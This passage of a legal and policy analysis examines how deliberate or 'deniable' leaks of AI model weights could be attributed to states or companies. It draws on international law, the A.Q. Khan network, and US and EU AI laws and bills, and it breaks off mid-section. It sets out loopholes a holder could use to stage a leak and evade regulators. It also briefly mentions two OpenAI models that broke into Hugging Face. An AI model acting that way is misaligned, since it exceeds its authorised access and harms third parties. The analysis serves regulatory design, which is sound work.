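A prosecutor who suspects a company of staging a leak can demand its messages and question its staff, but a government that suspects another government needs that government's consent to do either. The accusing government usually has to rely on intelligence it would rather not reveal, and any court it turns to will first ask whether the leak was the other state's act.

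The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) set out the usual test for state responsibility. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally accept most of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. No treaty yet appears to forbid publishing model weights, so attributing a leak to a state would matter mainly under a future agreement.

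### When a leak counts as the state's act

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces, which would include an army research institute. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when an official disobeys orders, as long as the official acts in an official capacity. If an engineer whose job at the institute is distributing models posts restricted weights against instructions, the leak is probably the state's act. If the engineer takes a copy home and sells it, the state can argue that this was private conduct.

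Most AI laboratories are companies or universities, and state funding does not make them organs of the state. The International Law Commission's commentary treats even state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they are exercising governmental powers. To attribute a leak from a separate laboratory to the state, an enforcer would have to use Article 8 of the commission's articles on state responsibility, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

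Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts. In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua sued. In its 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually known as *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, armed and organised the contras. But the court would not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses without proof that it had "effective control" over the operations in which they took place. *Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law* calls it somewhat questionable that control could remain unproven after such findings.

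In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test, called "overall control". A state meets it by financing or equipping an organised armed group and also helping to plan or coordinate the group's general activity, even if the state never orders the particular crime. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), a case about genocide during the Bosnian war, the International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility. The court went back to asking whether the state had given instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which the crimes took place.

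The table applies both tests to a hypothetical case in which an employee of a state-funded laboratory uploads restricted weights. The *Tadić* judges had armed groups in mind and might not have extended their test to a laboratory.

| What happened | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry told the employee to upload the weights | The state's act | The state's act |
| The director ordered it; the ministry funds the laboratory and helps plan its releases, but gave no order for this one | Probably not the state's act | Probably the state's act |
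| The director ordered it; the ministry only provides money | Not the state's act | Not the state's act |
| The employee acted alone | Not the state's act | Not the state's act |

The tests give the same result for a lone employee because the *Tadić* judges also held that a state is responsible for a private individual's act only if it gave specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. The results differ when a ministry shapes the laboratory's plans but leaves the final decision to the director. A government that wanted a deniable leak would have good reason to use this arrangement, and it would probably escape responsibility under the stricter test, which has the better claim to be current law.

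Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for an act after the event if it acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the International Court of Justice later held that the occupation had become Iran's act once Iran's leaders approved it and decided to continue it. Praise alone is not enough, so a minister who congratulates the engineers on a leaked model has probably not adopted the leak. A ministry that puts the files on its own servers and invites the world to download them may have adopted it, but a state that values its deniability will do neither.

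### Due diligence without proof of intent

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the court found that Serbia had failed in its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, though it did not find that Serbia had committed it. A more general duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its territory, goes back to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949.

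In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, yet it did not warn the ships. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It later ordered Albania to pay about £844,000.

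In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines there, or shift the burden of proof. But the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim can hardly collect evidence on another state's territory. The court repeated its statement about control in *Nicaragua*.

An enforcer could try the same approach with leaked weights. It would have to show that officials knew of the danger, perhaps because another government had warned them about a particular exposed server, and that they failed to do what they reasonably could. It would not have to show that anyone wanted the leak. The duty might require a government to set security rules for its strongest laboratories, act on specific warnings, investigate leaks and tell other states what had escaped. No court appears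 to have applied *Corfu Channel* to model weights, so this is extrapolation.

The duty may also require little of states. In *Nicaragua*, the United States accused the Nicaraguan government of letting weapons cross its territory to rebels in El Salvador. The court accepted that some weapons had crossed until early 1981, but not that the government was responsible. The United States, Honduras and El Salvador had together failed to stop the traffic, and the court thought it unreasonable to expect more of Nicaragua. A state with a badly guarded laboratory could similarly argue that it should not be expected to do better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had serious security failures in 2026 despite their enormous budgets.

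Nicaragua had closed off an arms route soon after an American complaint, and the court also treated that speed as a strong sign that smugglers had been using the route. That inference is reasonable, but it gives a government a reason to respond slowly to a warning about one of its laboratories. A treaty on weights could remove the incentive by stating that a quick response is not evidence of guilt. Later, the United States refused to give Nicaragua details of the traffic because it wanted to protect its sources. Nicaragua said it could not act without those details, and the court could not weigh evidence it had not seen. A government that wants its warning about a laboratory to count would have to make it specific, which would mean revealing some of its intelligence.

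*Corfu Channel* is also hard to apply here because it concerns acts contrary to other states' rights. Leaking weights onto a public network targets no particular country, and the harm comes later, when somebody elsewhere uses the model in an attack. A court might consider the laboratory's state too remote from that harm. A treaty could avoid the question by making the failure to secure the weights a breach in itself.

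### The A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's nuclear weapons. For more than a decade he also supplied nuclear technology to other countries, and people still dispute whether the Pakistani state was behind him. According to Squassoni's *Closing Pandora's Box*, he sold blueprints, components, complete centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), the uranium compound fed into them and, by some accounts, a weapon design. He began supplying Iran in the late 1980s and Libya in the early 1990s. American officials said he had also helped North Korea, but the Pakistani and North Korean governments denied it.

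Khan's customers exposed him. Under pressure from international inspectors, Iran admitted in October 2003 that it had foreign suppliers, and Libya revealed much more when it gave up its weapons programmes. On January 6, 2004, Pakistan's information minister called the allegation about Libya "total madness". On February 4, Khan confessed on Pakistani television, taking full responsibility and saying there had been "never ever any kind of authorization" from the government, according to PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004).

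President Pervez Musharraf pardoned Khan the next day. Lin, in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, says the pardon was given in return for help uncovering the network, and notes that Khan stayed under house arrest. According to Newsline (2004), Musharraf insisted that "no government official or military man was involved".

There were good reasons to doubt this. The army was widely believed to control the nuclear programme, and Squassoni points out that Pakistan's export rules exempted agencies of the defence ministry. According to *Pakistan and its proliferator* in The Christian Science Monitor, a Pakistani official said Khan had named two former army chiefs, Mirza Aslam Beg and Jehangir Karamat, as having authorised sales. Beg called the allegations a "pack of lies". Some experts interviewed by RFE/RL suspected that Pakistan, whose Ghauri missile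 was nearly identical to a North Korean one, had made a strategic decision to deal with North Korea. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister from 1988 to 1990, said that military officials and scientists had approached her several times about exporting nuclear technology.

Other evidence supports the official account. Bhutto adopted a policy against such exports in December 1988. In 2000 Pakistani intelligence officers raided a plane that Khan had chartered to North Korea, though they found nothing, and Musharraf removed him from the laboratory the following year. Khan reportedly made more than $100 million from Libya alone, which would have given him enough motive to act on his own.

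Khan's statements are of little help. He had reason to blame the generals while investigators were questioning him, and to clear them when he needed a pardon. Four years later, while hoping for release from house arrest, he said the confession had been false, according to Truthdig's *A.Q. Khan Takes Back Nuclear Confession*. The record as a whole makes it hard to believe that nobody senior knew about the sales. It is much weaker evidence that the government authorised them, and individual generals may have approved them without elected leaders knowing.

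Under the commission's articles, Pakistan might have been responsible even if Khan had acted against orders. He ran a state laboratory, and if he made the sales as its head rather than as a private trader, Articles 4 and 7 would cover them. It would be harder to say which obligation Pakistan had breached. As Squassoni notes, Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, so the treaty's ban on sharing weapons technology did not bind it. An agreement on model weights would likewise not bind any state that refused to sign.

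### Why weights are harder to trace than centrifuges

Most of what Khan sold was physical and had to be manufactured, packed and shipped, which took years and involved middlemen in several countries. Inspectors could later examine the equipment in Libya. Nuclear material also carries evidence of its origin. The physicist Michael Levi explained in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2004) that plutonium and uranium contain mixtures of isotopes (variants of the same element) that are hard to alter. Scientists can compare the mixture with what is known about a country's production plants, possibly even after a bomb has exploded.

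Leaked weights provide no such sample. They carry only whatever marks the developer added, and the developer may be able to forge those. Copying weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so a stock check will not find anything missing. One person can upload a model in a night. Khan's customers also knew who had supplied them and eventually had reasons to tell, whereas people who download a file from an anonymous account do not know who supplied it.

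The weapon design is a closer comparison because, like model weights, it is information that people can copy. Some reports said that the design Libya received contained Chinese text, which could mean that Khan had passed on a design that Pakistan was rumoured to have obtained from China. The text pointed to an earlier holder, as a fingerprint in a model would, but it could not show who had given the design to Libya or whether any government had agreed to the transfer.

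### Punishing states for lost nuclear material

Because intent is so hard to prove, some writers on nuclear terrorism have proposed punishing states without proof of it. In *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror*, a viewpoint article in the Nonproliferation Review (2005), Anders Corr argued that a government may be unable to retaliate against terrorists who set off a bomb, but it can retaliate against the state that failed to guard the uranium or plutonium inside. Under his proposal, the United States would do so if it could trace the material. The threat is meant to make states guard their stocks better.

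Corr's notes refer to negligent entrustment, an American legal doctrine under which people can be liable for handing a gun or a car to someone they know is unfit to use it. The doctrine fits a laboratory that gives weights to a customer with notoriously bad security, but it fits theft less well because the victim entrusted nothing to the thief.

Other proposals require a greater degree of fault. Decker (2011) proposes penalties ranging from financial reparations to military force for states that knowingly allowed terrorists to get nuclear material. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues for threatening retaliation over "willful inaction" in the face of catastrophic threats. These proposals are fairer to a state that was unlucky, but they bring back the problem of proving what officials knew.

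In his 2004 article, Levi took a position close to Corr's on the moral question. He wrote that a state that chooses to build nuclear weapons accepts responsibility for controlling them, so it should not matter morally whether it leaked material on purpose. But he doubted that retaliating against a country such as Russia would be wise.

Levi developed the practical objections four years later in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008). A government that found nuclear material missing and expected punishment for carelessness could only hope that nobody traced the material to it, and reporting the theft would end that hope. It would probably search alone, so other countries would lose their chance to intercept a bomb made from the material. It would also be less willing to let foreign experts help secure its sites, because what they learned there could later help identify its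 material.

Levi thought the threat would add little, since Russia and Pakistan already had reason to fear nuclear terrorism at home. He recommended promising not to punish states that report thefts, and instead pressing states on their everyday security, for example by making sales of sensitive technology depend on it. He considered punishing only states that hide a theft, but rejected the idea partly because outsiders would struggle to prove that the right officials had known in time.

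He made an exception for North Korea, whose leaders he thought might sell nuclear material deliberately. He favoured threatening it with limited, non-nuclear retaliation whether or not its leaders had authorised the transfer, because a threat that depended on proving intent would leave a large loophole. North Korea would also gain less by hiding a theft, since the United States could probably recognise its material. American policy has been vaguer, promising since 2006 to hold states "fully accountable" for helping terrorists get nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, a summary of a monograph by Robert Litwak, calls that phrase deliberately ambiguous. It concludes that governments can manage but not resolve the tension between punishing states and winning their cooperation.

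With model weights, the objection about reporting is strongest before publication. If a thief has copied a model but not yet posted it, an early report gives other governments and software companies time to fix flaws that the model could help attackers find. Once the file is public, the leak is already known, and a report mainly identifies its source. A treaty could therefore reduce or waive penalties for a state that reports a theft promptly and before publication. A state planning a deniable leak might report an invented theft to qualify, so the concession should also depend on full cooperation with outside investigators.

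Levi's point about self-interest applies less to model weights. Hardly any government would want terrorists to have its plutonium, but a government might well want its AI models used around the world, so the threat of a penalty could do more to deter leaks. The penalty would have to be economic, such as sanctions or restrictions on buying chips, because nobody would believe a threat of military force over a leaked model.

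### Governments that know and stay silent

A government with convincing evidence may still decide not to use it. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that many covert operations were never very secret. The target and much of the press knew who was responsible, but the sponsor did not admit it, a situation the paper calls "implausible deniability". British officials in the 1960s distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones, which ministers could still deny in Parliament despite some evidence of official involvement. President Nasser of Egypt, the target of one deniable operation in Yemen, knew enough about it to send the people running it a Christmas card.

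Victims often publicly accept a state's denial because an open accusation would pressure them to respond. Soviet and American pilots fought each other during the Korean War, and both governments kept it quiet. Lawfare, reviewing Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*, describes this as tacit collusion to stop a war from growing. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* adds that secrecy hides an intervention from hawkish members of the public, who might demand a stronger reaction.

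American policy on Khan followed a similar pattern, but for a different reason. The State Department told Congress in March 2003 that the facts about possible transfers to North Korea did not warrant sanctions. Asked about the pardon, its spokesman said he did not think it was "a matter for the United States to sit in judgment on". Six weeks later the United States announced it would make Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. Squassoni attributes this restraint largely to the fact that the Bush administration needed Pakistani help against terrorism. More evidence against the generals would probably not have changed the decision.

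Governments also keep quiet about violations to protect the rule that was broken. In 1969 the Nixon administration reached an understanding with Israel, which agreed not to reveal its nuclear weapons. American officials doubted that they could make Israel give up the weapons, and they feared that publicity would encourage other countries to build their own. A government that discovered a deniable leak of weights might keep quiet for similar reasons, especially if the treaty was new and several signatories were looking for an excuse to leave.

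A state behind a leak doesn't need a believable cover story as long as other governments would rather accept the story than act. Better tracing would not help much then. A treaty could give an independent technical body the power to investigate every leak and publish its findings. This would make it harder for governments to stay silent, though the body would still depend on them for money and intelligence.

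Accusing a state of poor due diligence would also be easier than accusing it of staging a leak, because the accuser would not have to call another government a liar. But a state that had staged a leak might gladly admit to carelessness, accept a modest penalty and keep whatever it gained from making the model public.

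## What laws require when weights escape

None of the AI laws and bills described here would punish a developer simply because its weights escaped. Some require developers to secure their weights, others require them to report a loss, and a few could make them pay for resulting harm. Most rely on the word "unauthorised" or a similar term, which is hard to apply when the holder secretly approved the escape.

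### Duties to secure weights

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the bill analysis *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), the framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The developer therefore has to plan for its own staff as well as for hackers.

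SB 53 doesn't say how good the security must be, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak practices. But if a developer promises that two people will approve every export of weights and then lets one person do it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives cautious developers some reason to promise little. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million in response to objections, and $1 million is small compared with the $60 million that a leak was worth to the firm in the earlier example.

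New York's RAISE Act, signed on December 19, 2025, has nearly the same framework requirement as California's SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists differences between the two, including that New York can seek $3 million for repeat violations and exempts universities engaged in academic research. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions that Illinois also passed a frontier-model bill in 2026. That law, the AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315), takes effect on the same day as New York's.

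The California and New York laws bind the company that trained the model. A customer, university or cloud host that only holds a copy has no duties under them, even though outside recipients probably leaked both LLaMA and miqu. Those two models would also have been too small for the laws to cover. Training the largest LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the laws' threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

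European law has a more demanding standard and much larger fines. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently broke the rule up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Because negligence is enough, the Commission would not have to prove that the company wanted the weights to get out.

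The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how to meet this duty. Signing is voluntary. Mistral signed and Meta refused, though the Act binds both. Signatories promise to protect against "unauthorised releases", unauthorised access and theft, and they must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. A model is exempt from these security commitments if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Read literally, the exemption applies whether those weights were officially released or leaked, so one leak of a strong model could end the commitments for every weaker model.

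The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. federal bill, would go further than the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to have a framework that secures "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements, and an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A developer could then break the law by having a weak framework, whereas a weak framework is hard to penalize under California's law.

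Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were debating a more general duty, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

### RAND's five security levels

Words such as "adequate" and "reasonable" leave a court or regulator to decide how much security is enough. The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably stop.

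| Level | Attacker the laboratory could probably stop | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A major criminal group, or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's intelligence service, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

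A court could use RAND's security levels to judge negligence. If a laboratory at level 2 lost a very dangerous model to a disgruntled engineer, a plaintiff could argue that it had ignored a threat that level 3 is meant to cover. A laboratory at level 4 that lost the same model to a foreign government's best hackers would have a good defence, because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. The court would need evidence of the laboratory's security before the leak, because the leak alone doesn't show its level. Each level is defined by the attacks a laboratory can probably stop, so some of those attacks may still succeed.

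None of the laws described here requires developers to meet a RAND security level. A March 2025 draft of the EU code would have made level 3 the minimum, but the final version lets each developer define its own security goal. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with a chemical or biological attack and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. A plaintiff could cite a company's recommendation as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable.

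The levels measure protection against people who want to take weights from the company, so they are a poor guide to whether a chief executive could leak the weights deliberately. Still, level 3 involves keeping copies on a few closely controlled systems, so an executive at a level 3 laboratory would probably need more people's help to stage a leak, and any of them could become a witness.

### Duties to report a loss

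SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to another suitable authority within 24 hours. Exfiltration of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists limiting the term to incidents that cause actual harm among the changes made to address opposition to the bill.

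This condition makes the rule nearly useless for investigating a leak. Suppose a frontier model's weights appear online in January and somebody uses them to cause an injury in October. The developer has no duty to report the exfiltration until October, when access logs may be gone and engineers may have left. It may also never learn that its model was involved in the injury. The legislature could have spared developers from reporting every minor intrusion, if that was its aim, by exempting failed attempts.

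New York uses the same definition but a shorter deadline. Gluck notes that a developer has 72 hours to report from when it learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. In California, the attorney general can seek a penalty only from large developers, so a smaller developer that trained a frontier model must report an incident but faces no fine under the Act for failing to do so.

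The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition. Any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights would have to be reported to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require reports in more cases. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would give developers seven days to report theft of weights, credible attempts at theft, or "evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated or materially compromised". It would also cover incidents that the developer avoided only by luck. Each report would have to describe, as far as known, the suspected attacker and the method of attack, so a company that invented a theft would have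 to give details that investigators could check. Neither Meta nor Mistral ever had to give such details. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says that a House bill on such reporting was introduced on June 25.

The table compares the reporting rules. The European deadline comes from the code of practice and the fines from the AI Act.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Loss of weights that triggers a report | Normal deadline | Maximum penalty |
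|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Unauthorised, and causing death or injury | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in effect | A serious security breach, including exfiltration | 5 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
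| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Any unauthorised access or exfiltration | 72 hours | $1 million per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Theft, a credible attempt, or evidence of exfiltration | 7 days | $2 million per day |

A company listed on an American stock exchange may have to disclose a leak even if it injured no one. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required these companies to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. But the rule defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on the company's systems, so it might not cover a leak from a customer's server.

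Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would help investigators more directly. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including weights and telemetry (automatic records of what a system did), according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The bill would generally apply to systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

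The bill would also create a legal duty to keep records, which would make it fairer to draw an adverse inference when records are missing. With a preserved copy of the weights, an expert could test whether the leaked file was the company's marked copy or an unmarked one. But a company can preserve only the records it has created, so one that never logged exports would have little to preserve.

### The federal bills in December 2026

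Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, and the leading ones were still changing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since issued a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

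The same article, dated December 4, describes two stricter proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block dangerous releases. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the outline its sponsors published on November 19 would make incident reporting mandatory and impose civil penalties for violations. By December 4 the bill was a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after passage.

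MONITOR and SAFE are the bills most likely to create a motive for deniable leaks, because under them a company could be refused permission to release a model it had already built. The reporting bills don't create that motive, and they would be more useful combined with a release limit than they seem on their own.

### Liability for harm

A person injured with the help of a leaked model would get little from the state laws. California's attorney general collects the SB 53 penalties, and the RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue. The victim could bring an ordinary negligence claim, but would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that its security was unreasonably poor and that this caused the injury. Causation would be disputed if a criminal misused the model after the leak, because American courts often treat a third party's crime as breaking the chain of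 causation unless it was foreseeable. A developer that had published warnings about its own model's dangers would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable.

Two proposals would help some victims. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported on October 7 in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes draft House legislation with the same aim. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits the case of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face better than it fits leaked weights. If a criminal downloads a model and orders it to attack a hospital, the criminal intended the attack, so it is unclear whether the developer would be liable.

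The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm from defects. A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that it never placed the product on the market. A developer whose unreleased model was stolen could use this defence, but it would have to prove that it had not supplied the model itself. Under a ban on deliberate release, by contrast, the enforcer would usually have to prove that the developer had supplied it. The defence would probably not be available for a model the developer already sold, though a court would have to decide whether the leaked copy was the same product. No court has applied the directive to leaked weights.

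### If the holder secretly authorised the escape

Suppose an executive tells an engineer to post a frontier model's weights, and the company then says they were stolen. If the July text of the FRONTIER Act were law and the truth came out, the company could argue that it had broken neither the security duty nor the reporting duty, because the transfer was authorised.

Whether a transfer is authorised depends on who has the authority to approve it. If the company's published framework requires approval from its security chief and a board committee, an executive who bypasses them has arguably made an unauthorised transfer, whatever their rank. Legislators could settle the question by defining a transfer as authorised only if it followed the written procedure and the company announced it at the time. Without such a definition, the company in the strongest position would, perversely, be one whose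 framework lets the chief executive approve anything.

A staged leak of a new model would also break the rules on transparency reports. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require a developer to publish a report covering a new model's risks and intended uses before or when it deploys the model. Both define "deploy" to include making a model available to third parties to use, modify or copy. A secret upload seems to meet that definition, so a company that staged a leak would have deployed the model without the required report. A leak that the company did not stage would be a security incident instead. The FRONTIER Act also lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new report for an existing model.

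A prosecutor could claim in one civil case that the company either failed to report a theft or staged the leak, and let the court decide which is true. This would work well against a company that said nothing. If the company had promptly reported a theft, however, the prosecutor would have to prove that it had staged the leak. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it is also exempt, so a company could hand a copy to a careless testing firm, expect the copy to leak and deny that it had deployed anything.

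Lying about the leak could itself be illegal. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover a false claim that a dangerous model was stolen. The corresponding clause in the July FRONTIER Act covers only the transparency report. But federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, punishable by up to five years in prison.

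The AI Incident Reporting Act might accidentally weaken that threat. To encourage honest reporting, it would bar courts from admitting a developer's report as evidence against that developer in any civil or criminal case. The government could still use the report to enforce the bill's own requirements, and it could prove other offences with information it obtained independently. But prosecutors charging the company with lying in a report would have trouble using that report as evidence. They could probably still use it against the employees who wrote it, since the protection covers only the developer. Congress could close this gap with a sentence removing protection from reports the developer knew were false.

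Secret consent could also defeat a law aimed at the person who takes the weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two Republican representatives introduced in April, targets foreign groups that extract the capabilities of closed American models. A model is closed if its owner has neither "willingly shared" the weights or other key information with third parties nor made them public. Extraction with the owner's express authorisation is not an attack under the bill, so a foreign group with the owner's secret agreement would have a defence if it could prove the agreement. The bill might also fail to protect a developer that had given copies to customers under licence, as Mistral did.

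Trade-secret law is similarly limited because it covers only people who acted without authorisation, but this limit could help investigators. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. An engineer charged with theft after leaking weights on instructions would have a strong reason to reveal those instructions, so a company that staged a leak would not want anyone arrested. An enforcer should treat a company's reluctance to name a suspect or help a prosecution as some evidence of a staged leak, although an innocent company might also want to avoid the publicity.

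Tolerated leaks cause less difficulty. If a manager ignores a warning and someone else posts the weights, nobody has authorised the escape in any ordinary sense, so the company must report it wherever the law requires unauthorised escapes to be reported. The company may also have broken its security framework by failing to act on the warning. These duties would be easier to enforce against a tolerated leak than a ban on deliberate publication, because the enforcer would not need to show what the manager hoped would happen.

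### Whether a leak counts as publication in export law

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most technology or software that is "published", meaning "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a public website. Lawyers usually read this rule to mean that an owner needs no licence to publish. A company that wants its weights public therefore does not need to disguise a release to escape these export controls.

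The rescinded Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion kept this exclusion. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except those weaker than the strongest published model. If a leak had counted as publication, it could have exempted both the leaked model and other companies' weaker models.

Khawam describes the licence requirement that Commerce imposed on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, which shows that the department can still control particular closed models without that framework. The regulations don't clearly settle whether the requirement would still have covered copies of the weights leaked while it applied, and no court appears to have ruled on this question for model weights.

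The definition of "published" doesn't specify who must have made the material available, which favours treating a leak as publication. It would also be odd to require a licence before sending a foreign colleague a file that anyone abroad can download. The argument against this is that a thief cannot lift the owner's restrictions. When LLaMA was on 4chan, its licence still limited who could use it, and Meta was sending takedown notices. Counting such a file as published would also reward whoever leaked it.

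International practice weakens the argument based on copyright. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, technology can be in the public domain even if copyright restricts its use. The EU's export rules contain the same provision. But the provision mentions only copyright, so a confidentiality agreement might still count as a restriction.

A sensible compromise would treat the first upload separately from later copies. The weights were not yet public when the leaker posted them, so sending them abroad could be an unlicensed export even if everyone who downloaded them afterwards was free to share them. The government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent, and a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. The leaker might reply that posting the file was itself publication and therefore exempt. An owner that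 staged the leak could argue this more convincingly than a thief, because the owner had the right to publish.

The rules on arms exports are stricter. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations also exempt information in the public domain, but one of the listed ways for information to enter the public domain is release "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency". The department has long held that posting controlled technical data online requires permission. In 2013 it told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its files for 3D-printing a pistol, although people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. In 2015 it proposed to state explicitly that data released without approval is not in the public domain. It never adopted that text, so whether such data is in the public domain is still arguable.

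These rules would cover weights only if the model fell within the US Munitions List, as one built specifically to design weapons might. For other models, the later history of the gun files is a more useful precedent. In 2020 the Commerce Department took over responsibility for many of those files and wrote an exception to its definition of "published", under which files ready to feed into a machine to make a firearm stay controlled even when they are on the internet. The department could write a similar exception for weights above some level of capability, so that neither a leak nor an official release would end the controls. That exception would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because American courts have treated some computer code as speech. It is unsettled whether weights count as speech, since they are numbers that a machine learned and hardly anyone can read them.

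## Whether liability for leaks removes the advantage of deniability

A ban on deliberate release requires the enforcer to establish why the weights leaked. A legislature could instead make the holder pay for every leak, whatever the cause. A holder that staged a leak could still deny it but would have to pay anyway, so in principle denial could become pointless. But a dishonest holder has several ways to pay less, and the liability deters it only as much as the smallest amount it can arrange to pay.

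### A model of the holder's choice

In the first section's example, a staged leak cost the firm nothing unless the enforcer proved that the firm was behind it. A more general model adds a penalty for the unproven cases:

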